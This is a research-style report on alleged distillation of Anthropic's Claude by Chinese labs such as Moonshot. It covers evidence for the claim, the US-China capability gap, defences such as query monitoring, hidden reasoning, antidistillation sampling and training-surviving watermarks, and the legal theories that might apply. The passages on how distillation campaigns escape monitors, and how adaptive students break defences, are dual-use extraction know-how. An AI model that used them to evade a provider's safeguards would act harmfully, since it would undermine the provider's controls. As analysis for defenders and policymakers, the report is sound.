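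The short gap between the releases of Anthropic's Fable and Moonshot's K3 is awkward for Kratsios, but it was longer than Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, suggested. Anthropic first launched Fable in June, 37 days before K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. It then withdrew the model at the government's insistence and brought it back on 1 July. Xia counted from that second date to K3's release on 15 July. He replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, and suggested a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

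Thirty-seven days is still very little time for a developer to collect the answers, filter them, fine-tune the model and then run weeks or months of reinforcement learning. Lambert therefore thinks distillation from Fable probably had no effect on K3 or GLM-5.2, though it could help their successors.

His objection rules out Fable as a foundation for K3, but Moonshot could still have trained K3 on Fable's answers at a late stage. Fine-tuning on a small set of answers can be quick, and it changes style and presentation more easily than anything else. Those qualities matter in front-end coding, where K3 did best, and they influence Arena voters. Kratsios could also be wrong about Fable and still be right that K3 learned from Claude. Anthropic had reported 3.4 million exchanges between Moonshot and Claude in February, five months before K3.

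Reports of Claude "watermarks" in K3 are inconclusive. A true watermark is a pattern that a provider deliberately hides in its model's answers so that it can recognise them later. Finding one in K3's output would be good evidence that Moonshot had trained on Claude's text. A Chinese model calling itself Claude is weaker evidence. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's answers, but conversations with Claude are also common on the public web, and any developer might collect them for pre-training. Neither kind of trace shows how much training on Claude's text improved a model.

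K3's weakness at cyberattacks may be another sign of distillation, a possibility raised in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Fable refuses most such tasks, so a model trained on its answers would see few examples. This is plausible, but K3 would have the same weakness if its developer had put little effort into cyberattacks.

K3's scores can't show where its abilities came from, since a student model can beat its teacher at some skills. But people who doubt the accusation sometimes rely on those scores. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Lambert thought it should be clear from the model that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

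The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues more convincingly in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but is "nothing close to the whole story", and that K3's size explains many of its gains. In a preliminary calculation, K3 fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. If Fable had given Moonshot a sudden lift, K3 should have scored above that trend. However, the trend itself may include a steady contribution from earlier distillation.

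Mowshowitz also cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pre-training is about eight months behind the American frontier. Its post-training seems closer. Distillation would produce this pattern because it helps post-training most, but good reinforcement learning would produce it too.

### The gap in months

The gap between American and Chinese models limits how much any explanation has to account for. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI, CAISI, Mowshowitz and Britain's AI Security Institute. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the Institute's results in *Import AI 465*.

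| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, short cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
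| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and leading American models | at least 4 months, most likely 6 |

The gap seems to have narrowed somewhat by the summer of 2026, from the 6 to 10 months that the AI Security Institute measured through most of 2025. But the newest estimate, which Ahmed (2026) reported on 27 November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is that the gap could grow to as much as nine months as restrictions on chips and distillation tighten.

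Some reports use percentages instead, which make the two countries look nearly equal. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cited a 2.7 per cent gap from Stanford's AI Index. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. These percentages depend almost entirely on which test is used. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 was within 2 points of GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, where nearly every strong model now gets nearly everything right, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which tests how well a model rewrites a program in another language.

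CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so developers can't train on its questions. On the public SWE-bench Verified test, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by less than 6 points. The gap may differ between the two tests partly because one is harder, but it would also differ if Chinese developers prepared more for public tests. Interconnects says they approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI warns that distillation may also have this effect, because a distilled model can do well on the skills its developer chose to copy and poorly on others.

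Test settings also affect the measured gap. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort on every benchmark, often with many more tokens than Fable or Sol used. The AI Security Institute found a somewhat longer lag for Chinese models on extended attacks than on short tasks, which suggests that short tests understate how far behind they are.

Comparing release dates can overstate or understate China's lag. A Chinese developer appears to fall further behind each day between releases, then to catch up all at once when it releases a model. Companies also release models at different stages of readiness. Users struggled to get answers from K3 in its first days because Moonshot lacked the capacity to serve them, while American companies usually arrange that capacity before announcing a model. American companies also keep stronger models for internal use, so comparing public models may understate their lead.

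The size of the gap between US and Chinese models can't show how much distillation contributed to China's progress. A lag of several months is consistent with heavy distillation, since a student model can't train on its teacher's outputs until the teacher is available. But ordinary competition would explain the lag equally well if Chinese labs have fewer chips and learn from what US labs have shown to be possible.

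### Other explanations

Chinese developers do original research that American companies use. DeepSeek invented GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, and a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running. But Epoch AI thinks the most important ideas have come from the companies with the most computing power, partly because testing ideas takes so much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

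Developers can benefit just from learning that something works. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced their own within months without needing o1's answers, sometimes with several times less computing. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release, though little information was public and they did not need the system's outputs.

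In February, Lambert called it misleading to claim that Chinese companies were much more efficient. By July he was starting to think that they get more out of their money, though he couldn't say why. One Moonshot engineer told him it helps that they are only trying to catch up. Brand, who had visited several of the companies with him, described teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their twenties, who all work on one model. The companies also have far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can keep more of their chips for training.

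Chinese labs may also have had more chips than outsiders assumed. Lambert and Brand believe that smuggling and the use of restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia increased substantially in the six to nine months before K3, though they gave no figures. Brand also said that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, had very likely trained its LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips.

Some knowledge may have leaked by other illicit routes. Toner lists a 2023 break-in at OpenAI's internal messaging system, the conviction of a former Google employee who took files on its AI chips, and a recent theft of four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. She doesn't claim that any of this material reached the companies accused of distillation. But gains from a stolen training method or dataset could easily be mistaken for gains from distillation.

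Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks distillation makes up for a shortage of expert-written data in China. American developers buy such data from a large industry of suppliers, and China had no comparable industry when he visited. He argued that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore turned to Claude, while Alibaba and Xiaomi could draw on data from their parent companies' other businesses. Anthropic's later accusations against Alibaba and Xiaomi undercut this distinction. His main point still holds, though, because a company that loses access to Claude can buy or commission data instead. In July, Lambert and Brand were already hearing of new Chinese suppliers.

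### What evidence would settle the question

A developer could measure how much more a model gains from the latest Claude's answers than from an older open-weight model's by training one copy of the same model on each, then giving both copies the same reinforcement learning. Brand doesn't expect anyone to publish such a comparison at the frontier, because the developer would have to reveal how it got Claude's reasoning. Chinese companies may well have run one privately.

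American developers of open models can legally download GLM-5.2 or K3 and read the full reasoning, which is better access than any distiller has to Claude. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune, and Lambert describes Inkling's scores as decent but short of the frontier. He and Brand argue that if a teacher model's answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up with GLM or Kimi. This is good evidence that distillation alone is not enough to catch up, but it doesn't show whether distillation is necessary or how many months it saves a developer that is already strong.

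Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, whom Stratechery quotes, interpret the same comparison differently. They argue that American open developers lag behind Chinese ones partly because they obey the terms of service and must wait for a Chinese model to learn from. They say distillation could account for a meaningful share of a Chinese model's advantage over American open models even if it accounts for a small share of the model's ability. Testing this would require American and Chinese developers with similar computing power and experience, and few such pairs exist.

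Comparisons over time may be more informative. If distillation matters a great deal, a Chinese model should improve most in the skills where a new American model has just moved ahead, and only after its developer has had time to collect answers. Improvements that come earlier, or in fields where American models refuse to help, must have another source. A loss of access would be a sharper test, because the companies that relied most on Claude should then fall behind rivals such as ByteDance and Tencent, which are not among the six companies American agencies accused. Xu predicts only a temporary setback for companies that depend on distillation.

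## Can AI companies keep distillers out?

An AI company can refuse to sell to distillers, or it can make the answers it sells less useful as training data. Both are hard because distillers and honest customers want the same clear, correct answers. Most defences therefore also make the service worse for honest customers.

### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic's ban on sales to China and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries works only if the company knows who its customers are. In February Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people most often used to set up false accounts. Students and very small companies have few official documents, so the checks probably inconvenience them most.

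Some bans are mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3 per cent of the number of appeals. This ratio doesn't measure how often bans are mistaken, because not every wrongly banned user appeals, and some appeals come from users who were rightly banned.

An identity check shows who opened an account, but someone else may be getting the answers. A reseller outside China can be a real business with a real address, and the AI company still won't know who the reseller's customers are. Some in Washington want the law to require identity checks, but these would have the same weakness unless the requirement also applied to resellers.

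### Spotting a campaign

AI companies can learn little about a sender's purpose from a single request for help with data analysis, so they look for patterns across many requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and accounts that send as much traffic as a large business.

Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, tested in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* how much a company can learn from the content of requests alone. Khilar added 50 simulated distillers' accounts to real chatbot traffic and ran a monitor that looked each week for groups of accounts with unusually similar requests. It caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. Monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost none.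 Some campaigns that looked more like ordinary use escaped every monitor, but a small student model gained at most 42 per cent as much from them.

Honest users also act alike, such as when hundreds of students get the same homework. In Khilar's tests, customers who ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks, as often as distillers did. Better software can't fully solve this. Suppose a group of honest users behaves exactly like a campaign in a share π of weeks, and the company accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. No monitor can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. If π is 20 per cent and α is 1 per cent, a monitor can catch the campaign in at most 5 per cent of weeks.

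The distillers in the main tests also made up at least 14 per cent of the accounts. When they made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. Fifty distillers' accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05 per cent. Content is more useful once a company has some suspects. Given 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, the method could find nearly all the others, though Khilar set the thresholds under favourable conditions.

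The timing of requests can also link accounts, as Khilar (2026) showed in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next request. About eight accounts will be busy at any moment. With 40 unrelated people the number would vary much more. Khilar measures this with the ratio

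$$R = \frac{\text{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}{\sum_i \text{Var}(X_i)}$$

where $X_i$ is the number of requests that account i has in progress. If 40 unrelated people are each busy a fifth of the time, each has a variance of 0.16 and the total has a variance of 6.4, so R is 1. If the eight programs never pause, the total is always eight and R is 0. Starting from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, timing ranked a random remaining account above a random outside one 92 to 100 per cent of the time within 20 minutes, for several common kinds of software. But a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern, and some campaigns leave no useful pattern at all.

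Providers already act quickly on the accounts they detect. According to figures Khilar quotes, classifiers ban distillers' accounts "often in less than two hours", with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. In Alibaba's alleged spring campaign, each account averaged 26 exchanges a day, or about two every two hours. At that pace, a distiller who lost every account after two hours would need about 13 million accounts to collect as many exchanges as the campaign allegedly did with 25,000. The distiller could send requests faster, but sudden heavy use is one of the signs companies look for.

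These figures cover only the accounts that the classifiers caught, not the campaigns they missed. If a rate of 0.1 per cent means the share of honest accounts that a company bans by mistake, a company with 10 million honest accounts could ban up to 10,000 of them.

### Hiding the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning, as most providers of closed models now do, protects some skills more than others. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of protecting answers by training a 7-billion-parameter student model on 10,000 protected responses for each. Only removing the reasoning made a large difference. The student's mathematics score fell to 31.4, compared with 67.8 when it trained on the full responses. Its score in programming, one of the skills distillers want most, did not fall, probably because a finished program already contains most of the method.

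With this protection, the teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4 to 12.6. Jiang removed the reasoning after the teacher had finished, which shouldn't make a correct answer wrong, so the procedure probably removed many of the answers too. If so, the test exaggerates both the protection and the harm to users. A commercial provider that hides the reasoning still delivers the whole answer, so its customers mainly lose the ability to see where the model went wrong.

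Summaries may protect less than companies hope. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini could train a student about as well as the full reasoning, provided the student then had reinforcement learning. This weakens Lambert's view that data without the original reasoning would be very hard to train on. However, the researchers tested only mathematics, and the students had at most 3 billion parameters. Summaries also have other benefits, such as hiding passwords that a model has memorised.

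### Making answers harder to learn from

A provider can also change the wording of the visible text so that a student model learns less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known method. A teacher model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and the method steers it towards those that would most harm a student trained on them.

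The provider doesn't know what model the distiller will train, so it uses a small open model as a stand-in. It calculates which small change to the stand-in's weights would most increase its errors on a chosen test, then makes a second copy with that change. For each possible next token x, it compares the probabilities that the two copies assign:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(x) - \log p_{\text{stand-in}}(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

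Here ε is the size of the change. Training on a token with a high Δ pushes the student's weights in the harmful direction. The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$q(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

where T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. In the earlier example, the teacher continued "The film was" with "long" 9 per cent of the time. If λΔ is 1 for "long" and 0 for the other words, that rises to 21 per cent.

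In the original experiments, the teacher still solved 70 per cent of the mathematics problems, while its students did worse than if they had never trained on its answers. But those students used the text as they received it. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a student whose developer adapts to the defence. An ordinary student scored about 57 per cent without the defence and 34 per cent with it, while the adaptive student scored 52 per cent. The defence therefore reduced the distiller's score by about 5 points once the developer adapted. It also lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87 to 82 per cent and made its answers take 2.9 times as long to generate.

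Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, reached a similar conclusion. The student's loss could be about 40 per cent or only a few per cent, depending on what they assumed the distiller could do. They note that honest users who get a bad answer will ask again, so it makes little sense to assume a distiller won't. They also worry that lawyers and policymakers will rely on a defence that has passed only the easy test.

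Further training also weakens the defence. Javaheri and colleagues applied it at strengths that cut the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the students from the first two settings performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it made the teacher too poor to sell. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

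Accuracy scores also leave out some of the harm to users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the defended model reached the right answer but switched languages while reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes nonsense words and endless repetition. Such text would be almost useless to anyone trying to check the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues proposed blending the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model, which keeps the reasoning more readable but takes 1.6 times as long as undefended generation.

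AI companies can also have a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning after the teacher has finished. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) optimised the second model's instructions so that students trained on the rewritten text would perform worse. The rewriting cut a student's accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, and it improved the teacher's own accuracy because the second model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The student did even worse when the distiller paraphrased the text or used a training method that emphasises the most informative steps.

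These are the best results for any method of altering answers, but they may be hard to repeat at the frontier. The second model had 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion, whereas a company protecting its best model has no stronger one to correct it. Allouah and colleagues also found that this kind of rewriting can make the reasoning much harder to read. Ma and colleagues did not test the effect of reinforcement learning after distillation, which undid much of the protection from antidistillation sampling.

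Milder rewriting damages the text less but also gives less protection. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) left the teacher's answers unchanged and reported success with student models of up to 32 billion parameters, though Ma and colleagues call its effect limited. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the reasoning and still hindered student models after simple paraphrasing.

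The table lists the main results. Jiang's scores are for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the others are for GSM8K, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Defence | Study | Student's score, without and with the defence | Teacher's score, without and with the defence | Student's score if the developer adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the reasoning | Jiang | 67.8 → 31.4 | 78.4 → 12.6 | not tested |
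| Heavy paraphrasing | Jiang | 67.8 → 69.4 | 78.4 → 72.2 | not tested |
| Wrong answers to 30% of requests | Jiang | 67.8 → 66.6 | 78.4 → 60.0 | not tested |
| Antidistillation sampling | Allouah and colleagues | 57 → 34 | 87 → 82 | 52 |
| Blending with a weaker model | Allouah and colleagues | 57 → 39 | 87 → 82 | 49 |
| Optimised rewriting | Ma and colleagues | fell to below 20 | rose by about 3% | no recovery in two tests |

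Honest customers would lose less if the company altered only the answers it sends to suspected distillers, as the American agencies recommend. The risk would then fall on customers suspected by mistake, who may never find out that they are getting worse answers, whereas a banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal. Researchers who run standard tests from several accounts would be especially at risk, and they might publish misleading scores for the model. The agencies add that Chinese developers already check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

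According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code shows that the company already adds descriptions of non-existent tools to the hidden instructions in some sessions, and summarises the model's reasoning between its uses of real tools.

### Marks that survive training

Instead of making its answers less useful, a company can mark them so that it can later recognise a student that trained on them. In a common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each word, and the teacher slightly favours the green ones. A reader won't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. The owner then measures the average probability g that the student gives to green tokens over n test passages. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the chance that an innocent model would score at least as high is at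 most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

With half the vocabulary green and 10,000 passages, an average of 51.5 per cent gives a p of about 0.01.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a mark that a student model absorbs more easily because it favours mainly the green tokens to which a stand-in student already assigns high probability. This reduced the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 on GSM8K at the same answer quality, and the method worked even when the provider didn't know the student's design. A p-value of 0.01 is still weak evidence if a provider tests many models, since a hundred innocent ones could produce one false match. Testing more passages can strengthen the result. Providers can read the probabilities directly from an open-weight model, so Chinese developers who publish their weights are easier to check than those who don't.

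Ma and colleagues used a different mark, a secret link between a trigger phrase and a response. They put it in a tenth of the teacher's reasoning traces. Five questions were enough to identify an 8-billion-parameter student in every trial. For one 3-billion-parameter student, five questions worked 55 per cent of the time and 20 questions 99 per cent. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 2 per cent. Three attempts to remove the mark failed, and all three made the student worse at mathematics. However, the researchers assumed that the distiller used only one teacher, whereas the American agencies accuse all six Chinese developers of using models from more than one company.

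A watermark can't stop anyone from distilling, and it can't show whether a developer collected the text directly from the model, bought it or found it online. To prove that the developer ran fake accounts, the AI company would still need records of who used them.

### Sharing what each company knows

Each company sees only the part of a campaign that passes through its own systems. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with others, and the American agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. Khilar's results suggest that even a short list of confirmed accounts could give a company a valuable starting point. But sharing could also lead several companies to ban an honest customer because of one company's mistake. Competition law may also limit how closely rivals can work together.

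### Keeping the best models back

The strongest defence is to avoid selling a model's answers to the general public. A company could offer its best model only to customers it has vetted, or use it only inside its own products. Distillers could then collect little beyond what insiders and approved customers leaked.

This would be expensive. In the earlier example of a model that cost $2 billion to develop, losing half the sales to vetting would double the charge needed to recover that cost, from $4 to $8 per million tokens. Start-ups that build on the API might lose access, and some would probably switch to Kimi or GLM, giving more customers to the companies the restriction was meant to hold back. A company that acted alone would also lose business to American rivals, and distillers could use those rivals' models.

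Selling finished products would preserve more of the revenue, because the public could still use the model. But customers would still see the results, such as the code a coding product writes, and Jiang's student model learned programming just as well without the teacher's reasoning. A company could also sell to vetted customers first and open the model to everyone a few months later. That would delay distillers by those months, but the company would give up general sales while the model was newest and most valuable.

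A company would lose less revenue by withholding only one dangerous skill. Claude Fable 5's safeguards block requests about cybersecurity, and Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that these safeguards foiled a rival developer's attempt to distil that skill. Security professionals lose a useful tool, but most other customers hardly notice. A company could not treat coding the same way, because many of its customers pay for it.

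### Almost impossible, or not yet tried?

Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to restrict distillation completely. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts more of the blame on the companies. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China now at the American Enterprise Institute, calls their APIs "embarrassingly porous" and points out that hobbyists on the chat service Discord got into Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release. He argues that if companies want the government to treat their models' answers as strategic assets, they should protect them accordingly by verifying customers and watching for suspicious behaviour. He sees sanctions as a backstop.

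Fedasiuk also thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any customer can turn answers into training data, so the two disagree less than it seems. He wants to make industrial-scale distillation expensive. The evidence on detection supports him, at least for campaigns that depend on thousands of false accounts. Banning accounts quickly forces a distiller to keep replacing them, and confirming a few can help identify many more.

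Lambert's view is more convincing for data that reaches a developer by other routes. Khilar found that a monitor may not be able to tell resold access from ordinary use when the requests come from real people. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) notes that the trade in saved conversations is also harder to stop than direct collection. A developer that loses access to Claude can still switch to an open-weight model as its teacher.

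## Is unauthorised distillation illegal?

American officials often call unauthorised distillation theft, but no court has ruled on whether it is. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer who specialises in trade secrets, told the New York Times in June 2026 that this was unclear, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Unauthorised distillation breaks a contract. Whether it breaks any other law depends mostly on how the distiller got the model's answers, because US law gives the model's owner few rights over the answers themselves.

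### Breach of contract

A company suing for breach of contract must prove that it had an agreement with the customer, that the customer broke it and that the breach caused a loss. The first two are usually easy to show. Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms, and SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic's terms forbid distilling Claude.

The loss is harder to prove. A distiller that pays API prices has paid for every answer it received, so the company would have to claim for later sales lost to the student model. It would then have to show that distillation caused those losses, rather than the rival's engineering or low prices.

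The Copyright Act may also be an obstacle, because it overrides state-law claims that are really copyright claims under another name. Partly for this reason, a federal judge in California in 2024 dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that copied public posts from X's site. An AI company could reply that its customers made a specific promise when they bought the service.

A company that sues a distiller may collect nothing, even if it wins. To win, it must prove who was behind the false accounts, and customers who bought access through a reseller may never have accepted the company's terms. A judgment is worth little unless an American court can reach the distiller's assets or a Chinese court agrees to enforce it. Alibaba has substantial business abroad, but smaller developers may not.

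The nearest contract case so far is between two legal research companies. Fastcase sued Alexi for using licensed data in a generative AI product, and Alexi says the licence never ruled this out, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*. The dispute is about the meaning of one database licence, so it may not settle much about standard API terms.

### Copyright

Copyright protects original expression by a human author. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj 2026, Institute for Law and AI) explains that because a language model is not human, its answers are protected only where a person contributed enough to them. If a customer's own writing makes an answer original enough to protect, the customer is its author, not Anthropic. Copyright does cover the model's software code, but a distiller never sees that code.

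A recent ruling against a start-up that used Westlaw's legal content is less helpful to AI companies than it looks, because people wrote that content, whereas a model writes the answers collected in distillation. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the case was not about generative AI, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases soon. Patents don't help either, because collecting answers does not copy a patented method, and Sokhansanj notes that the leading AI companies have not claimed that it does.

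### Can behaviour that anyone can buy be a trade secret?

Federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. Acquiring a trade secret is illegal only if done by improper means. Tishler writes in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a model's weights and training methods undoubtedly qualify. But a distiller gets only the model's answers, and the law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product that is on sale to learn how it works.

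Sokhansanj considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed, because anyone with an account can get the same kind of answers that distillers collect. The case would be different if distillers had obtained information that companies withhold from customers, such as full reasoning traces or token probabilities, but Sokhansanj sees no evidence of this. Moonshot's alleged attempts to reconstruct Claude's traces might be an exception.

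Fedasiuk replies that access to a frontier model is not really public, because customers have to log in, pay, stay within usage limits and accept the terms. In his view, the secret is the behaviour that emerges across millions of answers, which a distiller can extract only systematically and at scale. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes a middle position. It suggests that capabilities extracted in aggregate "may meet" the legal definition of a trade secret, but calls this a novel interpretation. The institute has a practical interest in the question, because some of the sanctions it recommends depend on a finding of trade secret theft.

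The best precedent for Fedasiuk's view is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, decided by the Eleventh Circuit in 2020. The defendants used a bot to take more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Any visitor could look up a quote, but the court held that using a bot to take more than any person could collect may be improper, and compared it to photographing a secret from the air. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation. The 28.8 million requests that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba are also more than anyone could send by hand.

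Sokhansanj points out that *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code. By collecting enough quotes, the defendants obtained a copy of part of that database. A distiller that collects millions of answers still has to train its own model, with different weights. The court also assumed that Compulife had invited people only to look up quotes by hand. AI companies, by contrast, sell API access for software to use, and an honest business customer may well send millions of requests.

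False accounts support Fedasiuk's case on only part of the legal test. The statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means, so lying to get access probably counts. But the information must also be secret, and lying to get it does not make it so. AI companies advertise and sell the behaviour in question. Sokhansanj therefore has the stronger argument under current law, at least for answers that any customer could have bought. European law may lead to a similar result. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat outputs available to thousands of users as secret, though EU law lets a contract restrict reverse engineering.

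Sokhansanj also argues that the law should stay this way. If the government defined distillation as trade secret theft to punish Chinese companies, the definition would probably spread to private lawsuits in the United States. AI companies that trained on other people's writing could then stop others from training on their models' output.

### Computer fraud and wire fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and his purpose did not matter. By the same reasoning, a customer who is allowed to ask Claude questions does not violate the CFAA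 by training a model on the answers.

The claim is stronger if a company closes a distiller's account and the distiller returns under another name. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. The comparison is not exact, because a distiller with a new false account uses credentials that the company issued and sees only what other customers see. The stolen API keys that some resellers reportedly use are a much closer match.

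Fedasiuk thinks these schemes may also be wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by lying. A distiller that paid for its answers might argue that the AI company lost nothing. The Supreme Court weakened that defence in 2025, when it ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* that prosecutors need not show that a defendant who lied to win a contract meant to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers, or the use of the AI company's computers, count as property. A reseller that pays with stolen credit cards would be easier to prosecute.

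### Three cases

The table applies these laws to a university that trains a small model on 1,000 answers from its own account, an American start-up that trains on a Chinese open-weight model distilled from Claude, and a company that collects Claude's answers through thousands of false accounts.

| Claim | University | Start-up | Company with false accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Possible breach, tiny loss | No agreement covering the Chinese model | Clear breach, hard to enforce in China |
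| Copyright | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Trade secrets | Very weak | Weak | Disputed |
| Computer fraud | Very weak | None, since it never used Anthropic's computers | Plausible, especially after a ban |
| Wire fraud | None without a lie | None without a lie | Plausible |

Whether the university breaches its contract depends on the wording. According to Tishler, OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", which hardly describes a small research model. Little money is at stake either, since 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each cost $300 at $30 per million output tokens.

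The start-up's main risk comes from trade secret law, which can apply to someone who uses a secret that they "knew or had reason to know" another person had taken improperly. Tishler says it is not obvious how this rule applies to weights that anyone can download. Since the American agencies' advisory in September, a start-up building on Kimi could hardly claim that it had never heard the accusation against Moonshot. But the advisory does not prove the accusation, and Anthropic would still have to show that the answers were secret and that something remained secret after Moonshot published the weights.

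The company with false accounts could make itself harder to sue by buying saved conversations from resellers instead. It would then have no agreement with Anthropic and would not have used Anthropic's computers, so most of the contract and computer-fraud claims would be against the resellers. Trade secret law could still apply to the company, which may be partly why the theory appeals to people who want distillers punished.

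### Why has nobody sued?

No company or prosecutor appears to have brought a case over distillation itself by early December 2026. One reason is that Chinese defendants are hard to reach, but it can't be the only one. Elon Musk admitted in the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI that his American company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, yet OpenAI does not seem to have sued xAI over this. Musk also testified that AI companies generally distil one another's models, so any company that sues may face awkward questions about its own training data.

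AI companies do sue each other over trade secrets, but these cases involve employees rather than distillation. xAI accused OpenAI of acquiring xAI's training techniques from an engineer at a recruiting presentation. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the claim because xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received the information. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, arguing that xAI should never have filed the claim. In July Apple sued OpenAI, making much more specific allegations, including that a former employee had downloaded confidential files after leaving. Tishler concludes that companies need to investigate before they sue.

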